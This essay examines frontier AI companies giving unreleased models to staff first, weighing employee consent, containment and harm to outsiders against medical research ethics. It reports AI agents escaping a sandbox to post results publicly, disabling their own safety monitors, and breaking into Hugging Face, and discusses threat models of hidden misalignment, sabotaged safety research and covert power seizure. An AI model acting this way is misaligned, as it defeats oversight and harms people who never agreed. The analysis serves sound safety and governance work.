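# Employees and insiders as first users of risky AI systems

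## What it means for staff to be the first users

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually let their own employees use a new model before anyone else. This early access tends to last weeks or months, during which employees do their ordinary jobs with a system whose faults nobody yet knows well, and the company watches what goes wrong. Software firms have done something similar for decades. Makers of self-driving cars and doctors who run the first human trials of new drugs have too, with higher stakes. Whether the practice is sound depends on who bears the risk and how much anyone learns as a result.

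### From training to the public

A new AI model usually goes from training to staff, then to selected partners, then to the public. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, went through most of these stages in 2026. It showed signs of unusually strong abilities during training, and Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff got an early version on February 24, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks. Six weeks later, on April 7, Anthropic announced the model and opened it to partner organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, cites those six weeks as an example of how frontier companies generally use models internally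 before releasing them.

Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. A successor followed within months in two configurations. As Anthropic describes them, Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners.

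The stages can overlap. Before April 7, a small number of outside customers already had Mythos Preview through a research access programme. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* bases part of its case against the company on this early access. The staff stage can also be the last one. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, discussed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), covers a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company means to keep for internal use. Staff are then the only users, and what they find can help only with later models.

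Six weeks is not especially long for a company to keep a model in-house. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collects what little companies had made public about such periods. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished its Voice Engine model in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024.

### What the terms cover

A company dogfoods a product when its staff use the unreleased version for their ordinary work, so that they find faults before customers do. *Eating Your Own Dog Food* (Harrison, 2006) traces the term to television commercials in which Alpo's pitchman fed the brand to his own dogs, or possibly to a pet-food company president who ate a can of the product at each annual shareholders' meeting. Anthropic calls the practice "ant fooding". The team behind Claude Code, the company's coding tool, gives new features to all staff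 and some early customers first. Cat Wu, a member of the team, said it releases a feature to everyone else only once enough people inside the company use it and keep using it (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*).

Internal deployment is defined by who has access to a system, unlike dogfooding, which is defined by its purpose. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, also distinguish it from development, when a tool exists but is not yet used for work. An internally deployed system already performs tasks and produces value.

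In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object to defining internal deployment as exclusively internal use. They include any model that does privileged work inside the developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. They have a point, because under the exclusive definition Mythos Preview stopped being internally deployed on the day the first outside customer got it, even though staff use and its dangers may not have changed. The exclusive definition still seems better for the narrower question of who should go first, because staff go first only while outsiders have no access.

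Staged release means giving access to successively larger groups and deciding between stages whether to continue, pause or withdraw. A gate is a check that the model must pass before the next group may use it. In 2025, Stix and colleagues could not tell whether any company staged access within its own workforce. Mythos Preview is at least a small example. Only a small testing group had the model during the 24-hour review, and wider internal use began after research leadership had looked at the findings.

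Staff use differs from laboratory evaluation, in which testers choose the tasks in advance and score the results. In one such exercise, Anthropic puts each new model through 2,300 sessions in which a second model probes it, using about 1,150 scenario descriptions. Nobody needs the work the model does in those sessions, whereas an engineer who asks the same model to repair a payment system needs the repair and has to deal with its consequences.

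A red teamer deliberately tries to make the system fail or do harm, while an employee with a deadline hopes it will succeed. Anthropic also pays crowd workers, through outside platforms, to compare a model's answers, evaluate its safety and attack it. Testing is the job for these workers, whereas staff use the model to do some other job. One person can play more than one of these roles. For example, the security specialists who attacked Mythos Preview during the 24-hour review presumably used it for their normal work the following week.

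A company may give access to all its staff, to chosen teams or to a few senior people. Stix and colleagues note that company-wide access may include contractors, depending on their agreements. These users differ in knowledge and authority. A researcher who helped train the model has some idea which behaviours are new and which are old faults, while someone in marketing who asks an agent to explain a product feature probably does not. An executive can decide who else gets access, and can end it. Contractors are the easiest to overlook, but one was involved in the best-known breach of access to Mythos. Fortune (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, described how a handful of people in a private chat group reached the model on the day it was announced, partly because one of them worked as a third-party contractor. An insider here is anyone who has access because of work done for the company,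 regardless of who pays them.

### A test that is also work

An employee who asks a chatbot a question reads the answer before deciding what to do, so a bad answer does damage mostly when somebody acts on it. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by running code, sending messages or taking other actions with little step-by-step direction, so staff have much less chance to check its work before it takes effect. Kwon and Casper contrast a chatbot for outside customers, which cannot run code on the company's servers or modify its production systems, with an internal research system, which might do both and also launch training runs. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request.

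Internal models run with varying amounts of human steering, and Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose, among other things, whether theirs typically run without it for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Anthropic made agentic use the threshold for its 24-hour review, which was meant to keep Mythos Preview out of tools such as Claude Code until the company had some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems.

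Companies want a good deal of work from the agents for its own sake. In a survey by Anthropic, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and estimated that it raised their productivity by 50%. Charnock and colleagues cite a fourfold mean productivity gain among Anthropic's staff for Mythos Preview. Wu told Willison that by July 2026 an agent in the company's Slack channels was landing 65% of the product engineering team's code changes.

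Staff who use a new model at work are both testing it and trying to get their jobs done, and these aims can conflict. Testing requires them to watch the model closely and write down what they see, which slows their work. Anthropic observed this among its own staff, who gave Mythos Preview wider permissions and checked on it less often because it was more reliable than earlier models. The company calls the incentive to do so natural, but it means staff watch the model less closely just as it becomes able to do more damage.

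A cautious test also limits access to a few people, who bring few kinds of task. Anthropic lists this tension among the reasons its 24-hour review missed the behaviour that later worried it most. If a model writes most of a team's code, whoever orders a pause loses output immediately to avoid a harm that may never happen. The person judging whether the model is safe enough may therefore badly want to keep using it. Productive use doesn't invalidate the evidence, since real work is what makes staff use more realistic than a laboratory test.

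### Why companies start with staff

The practical case for making staff the first users is still strong. A workforce is much smaller than a public of millions, so a fault has fewer chances to hurt anyone, and the company knows who its users are. Many employees can also describe a failure in terms an engineer can act on. Buytaert develops Drupal, a web-publishing system, and uses it for his own site. His *Excessive dogfooding and zealotism* argues from this example that developers who use their own product have every incentive to fix its bugs, and that the feedback loop could hardly be shorter.

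A company can also withdraw a model from its staff much more easily than from paying customers who have built products on it. In the spring or early summer of 2026, a few OpenAI staff had monitored access to a model that could work on one problem for days when it began to do things that the company's tests had not caught. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited use. The new safeguards were deliberately conservative at first, and OpenAI has since tuned them to interrupt staff less often, so testing still conflicted with getting work done after access was restored.

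Confidentiality is the reason for starting with employees that most clearly benefits the company. Employees can try a model without competitors learning what it can do, and Stix and colleagues expect that advantage to tempt companies into keeping their best systems internal for longer. Secrecy also benefits the public if the model turns out to be good at breaking into computers. But it excludes the outside researchers, journalists and ordinary customers who would otherwise notice or complain about problems.

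### The argument in four premises

These reasons add up to an argument for treating staff use as a sound first stage of deployment. It needs four premises:

1. Staff agree freely and with understanding.
2. Harm stays small, reversible and inside the company.
3. What staff meet predicts what the public will meet.
4. The company acts on what staff report.

If all four conditions hold, the first people at risk have accepted the risk, little can go badly wrong, and everyone who comes later gets a safer product. All four are needed because consent and containment make the arrangement fair, while prediction and follow-up make it useful. Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. Even if every employee consented freely, that would not excuse an injury to a stranger, and a perfectly contained trial teaches little about the public if nobody in it resembles the public.

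Consent fails if an employee cannot refuse without suffering for it. Even without a threat, undue influence (pressure or inducement that distorts a person's decision to take part) would be enough, for example if a performance review compared one engineer's output with that of colleagues who use the new model. Consent also fails if people do not know what they are agreeing to, and the company may know no more than they do. Anthropic has acknowledged that it was not aware of how much risk the early versions of Mythos Preview posed when it first gave them to staff.

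An action would break containment if it crossed the company's boundary or couldn't be undone. OpenAI's long-running model did both in an internal evaluation. It was told to post its results only to Slack, but it got around the restrictions of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold it, and posted them to a public code repository. Other people read the results and built on them before OpenAI could close the entry. The leak was mild because the results concerned a way to train small language models faster. Anthropic's threat model for Mythos Preview describes a slower and worse route, in which a model with powerful access tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research, and the harm comes later. A person could also be responsible. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee who can rewrite a model's standing instructions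 could tell it to always act in that employee's own interest. Containment might also hold for this year's model and fail for the next. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* states that the risks of internal development and testing grow with capability.

How well a staff trial predicts a product's behavior after release depends on how closely the trial's users and uses match the public's. The prediction fails if the public includes people, purposes or languages that the workforce lacks, or if staff use a version with different safeguards from the one on sale. It can also fail simply because staff have too few conversations. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, staff who hold 10,000 have roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing it, while a public that holds 100 million will see it about a thousand times.

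A staff report changes nothing until someone with authority alters the model, its safeguards or the release date. The premise is false if staff keep quiet, if their reports get lost, if the company puts its schedule first, or if it acts only on the wrong signal. For example, a rule that features must keep their internal users will stop features that staff dislike, but not ones that they love and that harm other people. Anthropic describes its internal users' reports on a model's strengths and weaknesses as "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". That is fair, but it also gives a manager in a hurry a respectable reason to discount them. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these happened because, as Kwon and Casper note, information about internal use leaves the company only when the company chooses to release it.

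## Whether employees can freely agree to go first

The idea that insiders should take the first risks has a serious philosophical defence from medicine, which Hans Jonas set out in his 1969 paper "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects". Jonas thought that the main wrong in experimenting on people is that it turns a person into a thing used for someone else's purpose. He argued that signed consent does not undo this wrong, and that a subject escapes it only by understanding the experiment and wanting its result as the researcher does. Researchers meet that condition best, so Jonas wanted them to recruit themselves before anyone else.

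After the researchers, Jonas would look for volunteers among the people who are most motivated, best educated and least "captive", meaning least dependent on whoever is asking. Researchers should be more reluctant to ask people who know less, care less about the aim or are less free to refuse, and should need a more pressing reason to do so. Sick patients, who depend on their doctors, would be among the last asked. Jonas knew that this reversed the usual practice, because the people he wanted to ask last are the easiest to recruit.

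This only partly supports an AI company's starting with its own staff. Its researchers understand the model better than any customer will, and many of them took the job because they believe in the company's aims, so they do well on knowledge and motivation. But they do badly on captivity, because they depend on the company for their income. Jonas thought that merely calling for volunteers puts moral and social pressure on people, and that even the most careful consent procedure leaves an element of conscription. If that is true of an appeal to the public, it is more true of a request from one's manager.

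In *Beyond voluntary consent*, Fethe defends Jonas's claim that people generally have no duty to volunteer, but disputes the priority Jonas gives to committed volunteers. One reason to doubt that priority is that people who badly want a project to succeed may judge its risks poorly, which makes their agreement less informative even though their commitment makes it fairer to ask them.

### Scientists who experimented on themselves

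Medical researchers have often done what Jonas recommended. Lawrence Altman, a physician and journalist, told their history in *Who Goes First?* (1987). The cardiologist Allen Weisse later counted 465 documented self-experiments over two centuries, with eight deaths. That ratio, about one death in 58, isn't a reliable death rate because researchers had little reason to write up self-experiments that produced no notable result.

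Some of the survivors later won Nobel prizes. Barry Marshall shared one for showing the role of the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in ulcers. In 1984 he had swallowed a culture of it, developed gastritis and treated himself with antibiotics. Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *Self-censorship*, point out that Marshall understood the likely consequences much better than the medical professionals who doubted him. Werner Forssmann, another eventual winner, threaded a catheter from a vein in his arm into his own heart in 1929. According to *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, his employer dismissed him for it, so there is no reason to suspect that the hospital pressured him into it.

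Self-experiment gets more complicated when colleagues do it together. In 1900 the members of Walter Reed's US Army commission in Cuba agreed to test on themselves the theory that mosquitoes carry yellow fever. James Carroll nearly died after letting an infected mosquito bite him while Reed was back in Washington. Jesse Lazear caught the disease a few weeks later and died. Pugh and colleagues argue that worries about one person controlling another disappear when researcher and subject are the same person, but are more serious when the subject belongs to a team, which should then go through a proper consent process. An employee who tries out a model that hundreds of colleagues built is much closer to Lazear's position than to Forssmann's.

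### Threats, rewards and the rules on employees

Research ethicists say employees' consent needs extra protection because of the risk of coercion and undue influence. *Informed Consent FAQs*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, defines coercion as an intentional threat of harm, open or implied, made to get someone to comply. A manager who hints that engineers who avoid the new model will not last long is coercing them. Undue influence often works through an excessive or inappropriate reward, so a manager who keeps the best projects for those who take part may be exerting it.

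A company can forbid threats outright, but it can't remove every reward, since early access to a better tool is itself a reward. Undue influence can also be subtle. HHS gives the example of students who feel pressure to join a study because everyone else in the class is joining. An employee whose teammates all work with the new model already is in a similar position, and HHS considers the issues with employees essentially identical to those with students. Taking part might affect an appraisal or a promotion, and HHS counts this as a problem even if the effect exists only in the employee's perception.

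The US rule on consent, section 46.116 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), requires investigators to minimise the possibility of coercion and undue influence, and to give people enough opportunity to discuss the decision. They must describe the foreseeable risks and say that anyone can refuse or leave without penalty. Where appropriate, they must also warn that some risks are unforeseeable and promise to pass on new findings that might change a participant's mind. No consent form may make people appear to waive their legal rights or release the institution from liability for negligence.

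The international guideline on good clinical practice from ICH, a body that brings together drug regulators and manufacturers, lists drug-company staff in its glossary as vulnerable participants, alongside members of the armed forces and people in detention. People are vulnerable under this definition if the hope of benefits or the fear of retaliation from senior people in a hierarchy, justified or not, might unduly influence their willingness to volunteer. Stanford's *Use of Employees or Laboratory Personnel as Research Subjects* likewise calls the university's staff vulnerable because of their dependent positions, and tells researchers to avoid "even subtle coercion", including in minimal-risk studies.

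Vulnerability in this sense is a reason for safeguards, but not necessarily for a ban. The bioethicist David Resnik argues in *Employees as Research Participants* that a blanket ban could harm employees' welfare and restrict their freedom. He would instead require that joining, refusing or withdrawing have no effect on hiring, promotion, performance evaluation or other benefits, and that the consent documents say so. *Ethical Inclusion of Health Care Workers in Covid‐19 Research* (Lynch, Lundin and Meagher, 2021) advises researchers to send a general notice and wait for people to come forward, to keep supervisors and close colleagues out of recruiting, and ideally to hide each person's decision from anyone with power over their job.

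Lynch and colleagues also object to choosing employees because they are convenient. Hospital workers were a good population for some Covid-19 studies because they were exposed to the virus more often than other people. AI companies have better reasons for starting with staff, but convenience is surely a reason too.

### Whether the rules bind an AI company

Very little of this binds a privately funded AI company. The Social Security Administration's version of the federal policy, *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?*, covers research on human subjects that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that pays for its own testing is usually not covered, unless it is, for example, running a medical device trial. Even with federal money, ordinary staff use might not count as research on people, because the company is studying the model and not the employee.

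Labour law protects employees, and Lynch (2014), in *Human research subjects as human research workers*, argues that it is in several ways more protective than the rules for research subjects. But labour law generally lets an employer decide which tools people use at work, so in practice an employee's agreement to the job also covers using the new model, and the employer doesn't have to ask again.

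European data-protection authorities largely reject employee consent as a basis for processing personal data. In 2017 their joint working party concluded that employers can hardly ever rely on consent to process data about their staff, except where people can say no and suffer nothing for it, as Wikborg Rein's *The WP29 Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2018) reports. The working party's successor advises against relying on consent because employers can hardly prove that staff agreed without fear, according to the Czech site danovky.cz. Consent bundled into the employment contract is especially suspect, as Mondaq's *Article 29 Data Protection Working Party WP29 GDPR Guidelines on Consent* explains. Osborne Clarke's *Article 29 Working Party issues new guidance on data processing at work* (2017) describes a broad reading of "employee" that includes contractors and freelancers.

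An employer may still process the data, but it needs another justification. Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Opinion on Data Processing at Work* gives the example of data that a company needs to pay someone. These rules cover personal data, not the use of risky models, but the same reasoning seems to apply. If an employee's agreement is weak evidence, the company has to defend the practice on its merits and remains responsible for it even if the employee has signed.

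### The death of Ellen Roche

Ellen Roche was a 24-year-old technician at the Johns Hopkins asthma centre in Baltimore. In 2001 she joined a study in which healthy volunteers inhaled hexamethonium, a drug for high blood pressure, so that doctors could learn which reflex protects healthy lungs against asthma attacks. She developed a cough, got worse over the following week, was put on a ventilator and died.

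On paper, Roche was close to the volunteer Jonas had in mind. Higgins (2013) reports in *Planning for the Unexpected*, a talk on employees as research participants, that she worked in the field and had taken part in many of the centre's earlier studies. She received $365 and time off during the working day, and most of the other participants were employees too. Nothing suggests that anyone threatened her, and $365 is not an irresistible sum, but Higgins lists a "culture of possible coercion" among the institutional problems in the case. In 2002, a Hopkins committee was working on how to protect staff who might join a supervisor's study for fear of losing their jobs (The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2002).

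The clearest failure was a lack of information. *Consent form blamed in fatality at Johns Hopkins* (2001) reports that Hopkins's own investigators called the consent form "inadequate" and concluded that the review board should not have approved it. The researcher's evidence that inhaling the drug was safe came from four studies with 20 patients in all. Even if none of the 20 had suffered a serious reaction, the true rate of such reactions could have been as high as one in seven. Roche's experience in asthma research could not make up for safety data that nobody had.

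Familiarity with research can even make consent worse. Higgins describes an imaginary research employee who agrees to give samples for a colleague's study. Everyone assumes he knows how studies work, so nobody takes him through the consent process properly, and he later realises that he has given his colleagues access to his medical records for five years or more. In another scenario, a nurse in her first week is asked to join several studies and hears that everyone working there has enrolled in them.

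AI companies could easily make the same mistake by assuming that people who build models for a living don't need a warning about a new one. Even the people who built it may not know how risky it is, as happened with Mythos Preview.

### Vaccinating the developers in 2020

In 2020 vaccine developers in China and Russia gave their staff experimental Covid-19 vaccines. Sinopharm, a Chinese state company, boasted that employees, including top executives, had taken its vaccine before the government approved any human trial, the Associated Press reported in July. Sinovac, a private company in Beijing, offered its vaccine to staff and their families while the final trials were still running, and its chief executive told Reuters in September that about 90% had accepted. In Russia the director of the state Gamaleya Institute said in May that its researchers had injected themselves before human trials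 began. A Russian association of clinical-trial organisations condemned this as a breach of research rules.

The executives at least shared the risk, which answers the complaint that bosses expose only their subordinates. But their participation probably also made refusal harder, because a laboratory assistant who declines the injection after the director has had it appears to doubt the product.

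Sinovac said its offer was voluntary, and a 90% acceptance rate is consistent with that. Staff had good reason to fear the virus, knew something about vaccines and stood to gain protection, whereas Roche had nothing medical to gain. But we would expect a similar rate if staff had felt unsafe refusing. How the company later treated the 10% who declined would be better evidence of whether the offer was voluntary than the acceptance rate.

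### Required use and required data

Since 2025, AI companies have reportedly required employees to use AI as well as inviting them to. In June 2025 Business Insider published extracts from a memo in which a senior Microsoft executive told managers that using AI was no longer optional and that they should consider it when assessing performance. Later that year Meta told its staff that it would assess them on their "AI-driven impact" from 2026. These policies concerned AI tools in general, many of them already public, so they don't prove that anybody had to go first, but they do make refusal harder. If employees have to use AI and their usual tool switches to an unreleased model, they will probably use that model.

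xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, asked for personal data as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company had told staff who train its chatbot to supply recordings of their faces and voices for its animated companions, under a licence with no time limit. Some worried that their likeness might end up in deepfakes. The company told them that supplying the data was a job requirement. If refusing would cost someone their job, the HHS definition of coercion fits fairly well. A company might answer that recording is simply part of the work, as it is for an actor, but then it should say so when it hires people.

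### The privacy cost of logging staff

A company can't see what a new model does for its staff without also seeing what they ask it to do. Records of whole sessions might contain a question about a diagnosis, a draft complaint about a manager or a cover letter for another job.

*Ethical Considerations for Enrolling “Invested Parties” in Large-Scale Clinical Studies* (Owens, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) describes the medical version of this problem, drawing on a large American study of long Covid. In one of its vignettes, loosely based on real experiences, an investigator reviewing files learns about colleagues' medical histories and can't tell whether they know. In another, study coordinators have to take psychiatric interviews that they know how to score, and may be tempted to give the answers their colleagues want. Staff who know that someone reads their sessions with a model lose privacy,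 and they may similarly ask it only respectable questions, which would deprive the company of evidence.

Making the logs optional would defeat their purpose, because an employee who meant to misuse the model would opt out. Consent therefore offers employees little protection here, and they have to be protected mostly by limits on who reads the logs. WCG's *Employees as Research Participants*, from a company that runs research review boards, suggests using coded data or restricting a supervisor's access to an employee's identified data. An AI company could let its safety team read staff sessions but keep them from managers and rule out using them in appraisals.

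### A founder, a junior engineer and a contractor

How free the choice is depends heavily on who makes it. A founder has no boss to fear and usually understands the model well. The founder's fortune depends on the model, but their consent probably still counts. Pugh and colleagues are sceptical of the argument that the prospect of scientific glory distorts judgement, since a decision can bring someone great benefits and still be their own, and the same seems true of money. But founders can consent only for themselves. Lynch and colleagues note that researchers who expose themselves to their own treatments can signal confidence or overconfidence, and junior staff have no easy way to tell which.

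A junior engineer on an H-1B visa, the usual US work visa for skilled foreigners, generally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Even if nobody makes a threat, wondering whether a refusal will come up at the next promotion round is enough to put pressure on the engineer to agree.

Shares add to the pressure less obviously. They typically vest over several years, so the engineer would lose some of them if she resigned early over a bad model. They also make it less attractive to report a fault that would delay the model's release. But she holds them whether or not she tries the new model, so they are not a reward for taking part and don't fit the usual idea of undue influence.

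Confidentiality removes another protection, the chance to get outside advice. HHS tells review boards to consider whether a setting discourages people from seeking advice from others. An engineer who must keep an unreleased model secret can't describe it to a friend at another company or to an outside safety researcher. Secrecy can also continue after employees leave. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Vox reported on it.

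Contractors are usually even worse off than employees, because they have no shares, less information and an agency that can replace them at short notice. Lynch and colleagues define "employee" to include anyone in a working relationship with the people running or supporting a study, and note that even workers with considerable independence may fear losing contracts. The agency may promise a contractor that declining has no consequences, but the AI company decides whether to renew the contract.

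### Well-paid staff and test pilots

Many people at leading AI companies don't look vulnerable. They earn high salaries, could find another job quickly and know as much about the model's risks as anybody. Some of the research-ethics literature supports this view. Lynch and colleagues think that health workers are among the people best able to understand the uncertainties of a trial. HHS once advised that payment should not be so high that people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. It later deleted the sentence, explaining that payment can compensate for risk and be an acceptable motive for taking part. Using a new chatbot is also physically much less dangerous than inhaling an untested drug. A senior researcher with savings and other offers probably does agree freely.

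The argument that employees can freely agree holds less well for people in marketing or customer support, who may have neither the researcher's knowledge nor her job offers. Even the researcher may only be able to choose which company's unreleased model she tries first, if the other employers in her field also expect staff to use theirs.

Few people think employers wrong test pilots by asking them to fly aircraft that nobody has flown before. Test pilots chose this job and trained for it. They know beforehand what each flight is meant to test, and they can break off when something looks wrong. Manufacturers don't ask their office staff to join first flights. Among AI staff, red teamers are the closest equivalent to test pilots, since their job is to find faults. An office worker whose assistant switches overnight to an unreleased model is more like a passenger. The comparison also leaves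 out the risk to outsiders, since an AI agent can harm people who were never asked to agree.

### When agreement would count

Employees' agreement would mean little unless they had a workable alternative. HHS says that students who decline to join a study should have another way to earn the same credit, with comparable time and effort. Similarly, an engineer who declines would need to keep the previous model and have a manager adjust their targets to fit. If the new model is far more productive, the adjustment may be too large for the company to make honestly. The company would then do better to call using the model an assigned duty, and accept full responsibility for the consequences, than to describe the staff as volunteers.

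Who asks employees to take part also matters. Northeastern University's *Research involving employees, colleagues, and/or subordinates* (2025) recommends using a third party with no supervisory role, posting notices instead of approaching people one by one, and stating clearly which activities are optional and which are ordinary duties. Beaumont, the hospital whose policy Higgins presents, goes further and bars employees who report to the lead researcher, directly or through their own supervisor, from studies that carry more than minimal risk and offer no treatment. An AI company that copied this rule would exclude some of the people who understand the model best, which is roughly the opposite of what Jonas wanted. The exclusion may still be justified for the riskiest tests, because those people also find it hardest to refuse the person who built the model.

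Before asking staff to agree, the company should tell them what faults testers have found, what permissions the model has, who reads the logs, and which questions nobody has examined yet. If something worse turns up after they start, the company should tell everyone and ask again. It should also let people discuss the decision with an adviser outside their team, and should not ask them to accept liability for damage an agent does while following ordinary instructions.

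Someone also has to be able to check whether employees felt free to refuse, which can conflict with protecting their privacy. Higgins reports that Beaumont does not require researchers to keep a list of employees who join studies, because a list threatens confidentiality. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention does require one, so that a review board can interview participants if somebody alleges coercion. An AI company that logs access already has such a list and only needs to decide who may use it. It could give the list to someone independent of the product team, who would ask a sample of users and some of those who declined what they thought would happen if they said no.

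## Risks that reach people who never agreed

An employee can accept a risk only for herself. When Werner Forssmann threaded a catheter into his own heart, he was practically the only person he could injure, so his consent covered the risks. But when an engineer tries out an AI agent that can reach other people, her consent, however freely given, does not permit the company to put them at risk.

### An engineer and thirty strangers

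Suppose an engineer has read every warning about an unreleased agent, could refuse without penalty and is keen to try it. She gives it a browser and access to her email account, and asks it to organise a small workshop by finding thirty researchers at other institutions, inviting them and booking a room. It might make a harmless mistake, such as booking the wrong day, but it might also promise travel money that nobody has approved, leading a researcher to buy a ticket. Or, if it can't find an address on a university's public pages, it might get into pages meant for the university's staff. The engineer agreed to risk a wasted afternoon and perhaps some embarrassment, but the researcher and the university never agreed to any risk and don't know they face one.

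She could read each message before it goes out. She would probably catch the false promise, and if she missed it, she would at least be responsible for it, but the recipients still would not have agreed to take part. Reading the messages would not protect the university either, because the agent visits the pages before it writes anything. She could also tell recipients that an experimental AI system is writing to them, which lets them ignore the message, though company secrecy may stop her from telling them anything useful about the model.

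Society lets drivers impose small risks on pedestrians without asking them because manufacturers test cars, drivers need licences and insurers pay for damage, not because drivers accept the risk to themselves. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the operator's agreement to be in the car had not made the pedestrian any safer. A company therefore needs something other than its employees' consent to justify the risk to outsiders. It could show, for instance, that the risk is no greater than what people already tolerate from released software. That is hard to show for an unreleased model, because staff are supposed to discover its risks by using it.

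### Danger before release

In January 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The paper argues that safety checks just before release suit products that mainly endanger the customer, such as toys and cars. A powerful AI model, however, can harm the public even when its developer only possesses it or uses it in-house. METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens, which researchers must secure long before anyone makes a product from them. If a company also keeps the model secret until launch, the public bears the risk without knowing about it.

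Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, argued in April 2025 that companies have less reason to make internal versions of their models safe. Unlike a public failure, an internal one may not drive away customers or damage the company's reputation. Safeguards also tend to make a model less useful, which gives staff a reason to prefer weaker safeguards. Limiting access to staff can therefore mean that fewer people use a more dangerous version. Whether this makes outsiders safer depends on how the harm would reach them.

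### Agents that go beyond their task

The total harm from agents that exceed their instructions is the number of sessions times the average harm per session. In the earlier example, with 10,000 staff sessions and 100 million public ones, the average staff session would have to be 10,000 times as harmful as the average public one for the totals to match. For most faults the difference will be far smaller, so allowing only staff to use the system greatly reduces the risk.

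But the multiplier could be very large for a few rare faults. Stix and colleagues point out that an internal system might be able to change its own training, its successors' training or the tools that monitor it. A customer's agent normally can't do any of this. An internal agent with such permissions and no working safeguards could do more damage in one session than a public chatbot does in millions. Limiting access to staff therefore makes accidents rarer but does little to limit how bad the worst one could be.

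### Theft of the model

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model elsewhere with enough computers. METR notes that a company can end the risks of internal use by stopping it, but the risk of theft remains because the weights still exist. Restricting use to staff therefore leaves this risk roughly unchanged. Security depends on who can copy the weights, who may not be the same people who can use the model. METR concedes that secrecy helps a little, since thieves may not know there is anything to steal.

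Stix and colleagues list foreign states, terrorist groups and competitors among those who might steal an AI system. If they stole an internal version that never had the public version's safeguards, they would not have to remove those safeguards.

### Misuse by insiders and concentrated power

Keeping a model among staff helps prevent ordinary misuse, because the public includes people who want help with fraud. But employees can misuse a model too, for what METR calls ideological or practical reasons, and they have opportunities that no customer has. The threats that Stix and colleagues list include an employee who tampers with the next model's training so that it, and the models built from it, stay loyal to that employee.

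A larger concern is that a company could gain power without outsiders noticing. In one hypothetical case, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and gradually begin to use it for their own ends. Corporate wrongdoing usually needs the help of many people, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist, but AI systems could do much of that work instead. In the extreme case, the group uses these systems to seize political power. In a slower version, governments come to depend on the company's systems until the company holds power that nobody voted to give it.

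Stix and colleagues think outsiders might see no warning, because the company could improve its models mostly through better software, without building conspicuous new data centres. Their rough calculation of the possible speed assumes that better algorithms normally cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, and that AI systems doing research inside the company would cut it to a ninth. A ninth is a third of a third, so the company would make two years' normal progress in one. Governments would have half as long to prepare, possibly without knowing that they needed to.

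How likely any of this is remains a matter of judgement, and a coup is far more extreme than the example of an engineer's workshop invitations. But limiting access raises this risk, because, as Stix and colleagues observe, hardly anyone can hold a company's leaders to account if only they can use a system. Restricting a model to a few senior people in response to accidents therefore makes an abuse of power easier to hide, even though it makes another accident less likely.

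### Faults that pass into later systems

A company's staff, rather than its customers, usually write the training code for its next model, often with the current model's help. If a faulty model writes the tests that its successor has to pass, the successor may learn to exploit the fault, and the people who use it a year later will bear the consequences. The company could not have asked for their consent because it did not yet know who they would be.

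Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that hides its misalignment while it works on safety research or monitoring tools, although an honest mistake could do similar damage. They also expect companies to replace the models doing this work as soon as better ones exist, perhaps faster than anyone can check them. Restricting a model to staff does not protect against these risks, and may increase them if staff use it mainly to build other AI systems. Security systems are also exposed. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). The company did not rate these cases among its most severe (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System*, 2026).

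### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had deliberately left off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to see the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that it had never intended to release that model.

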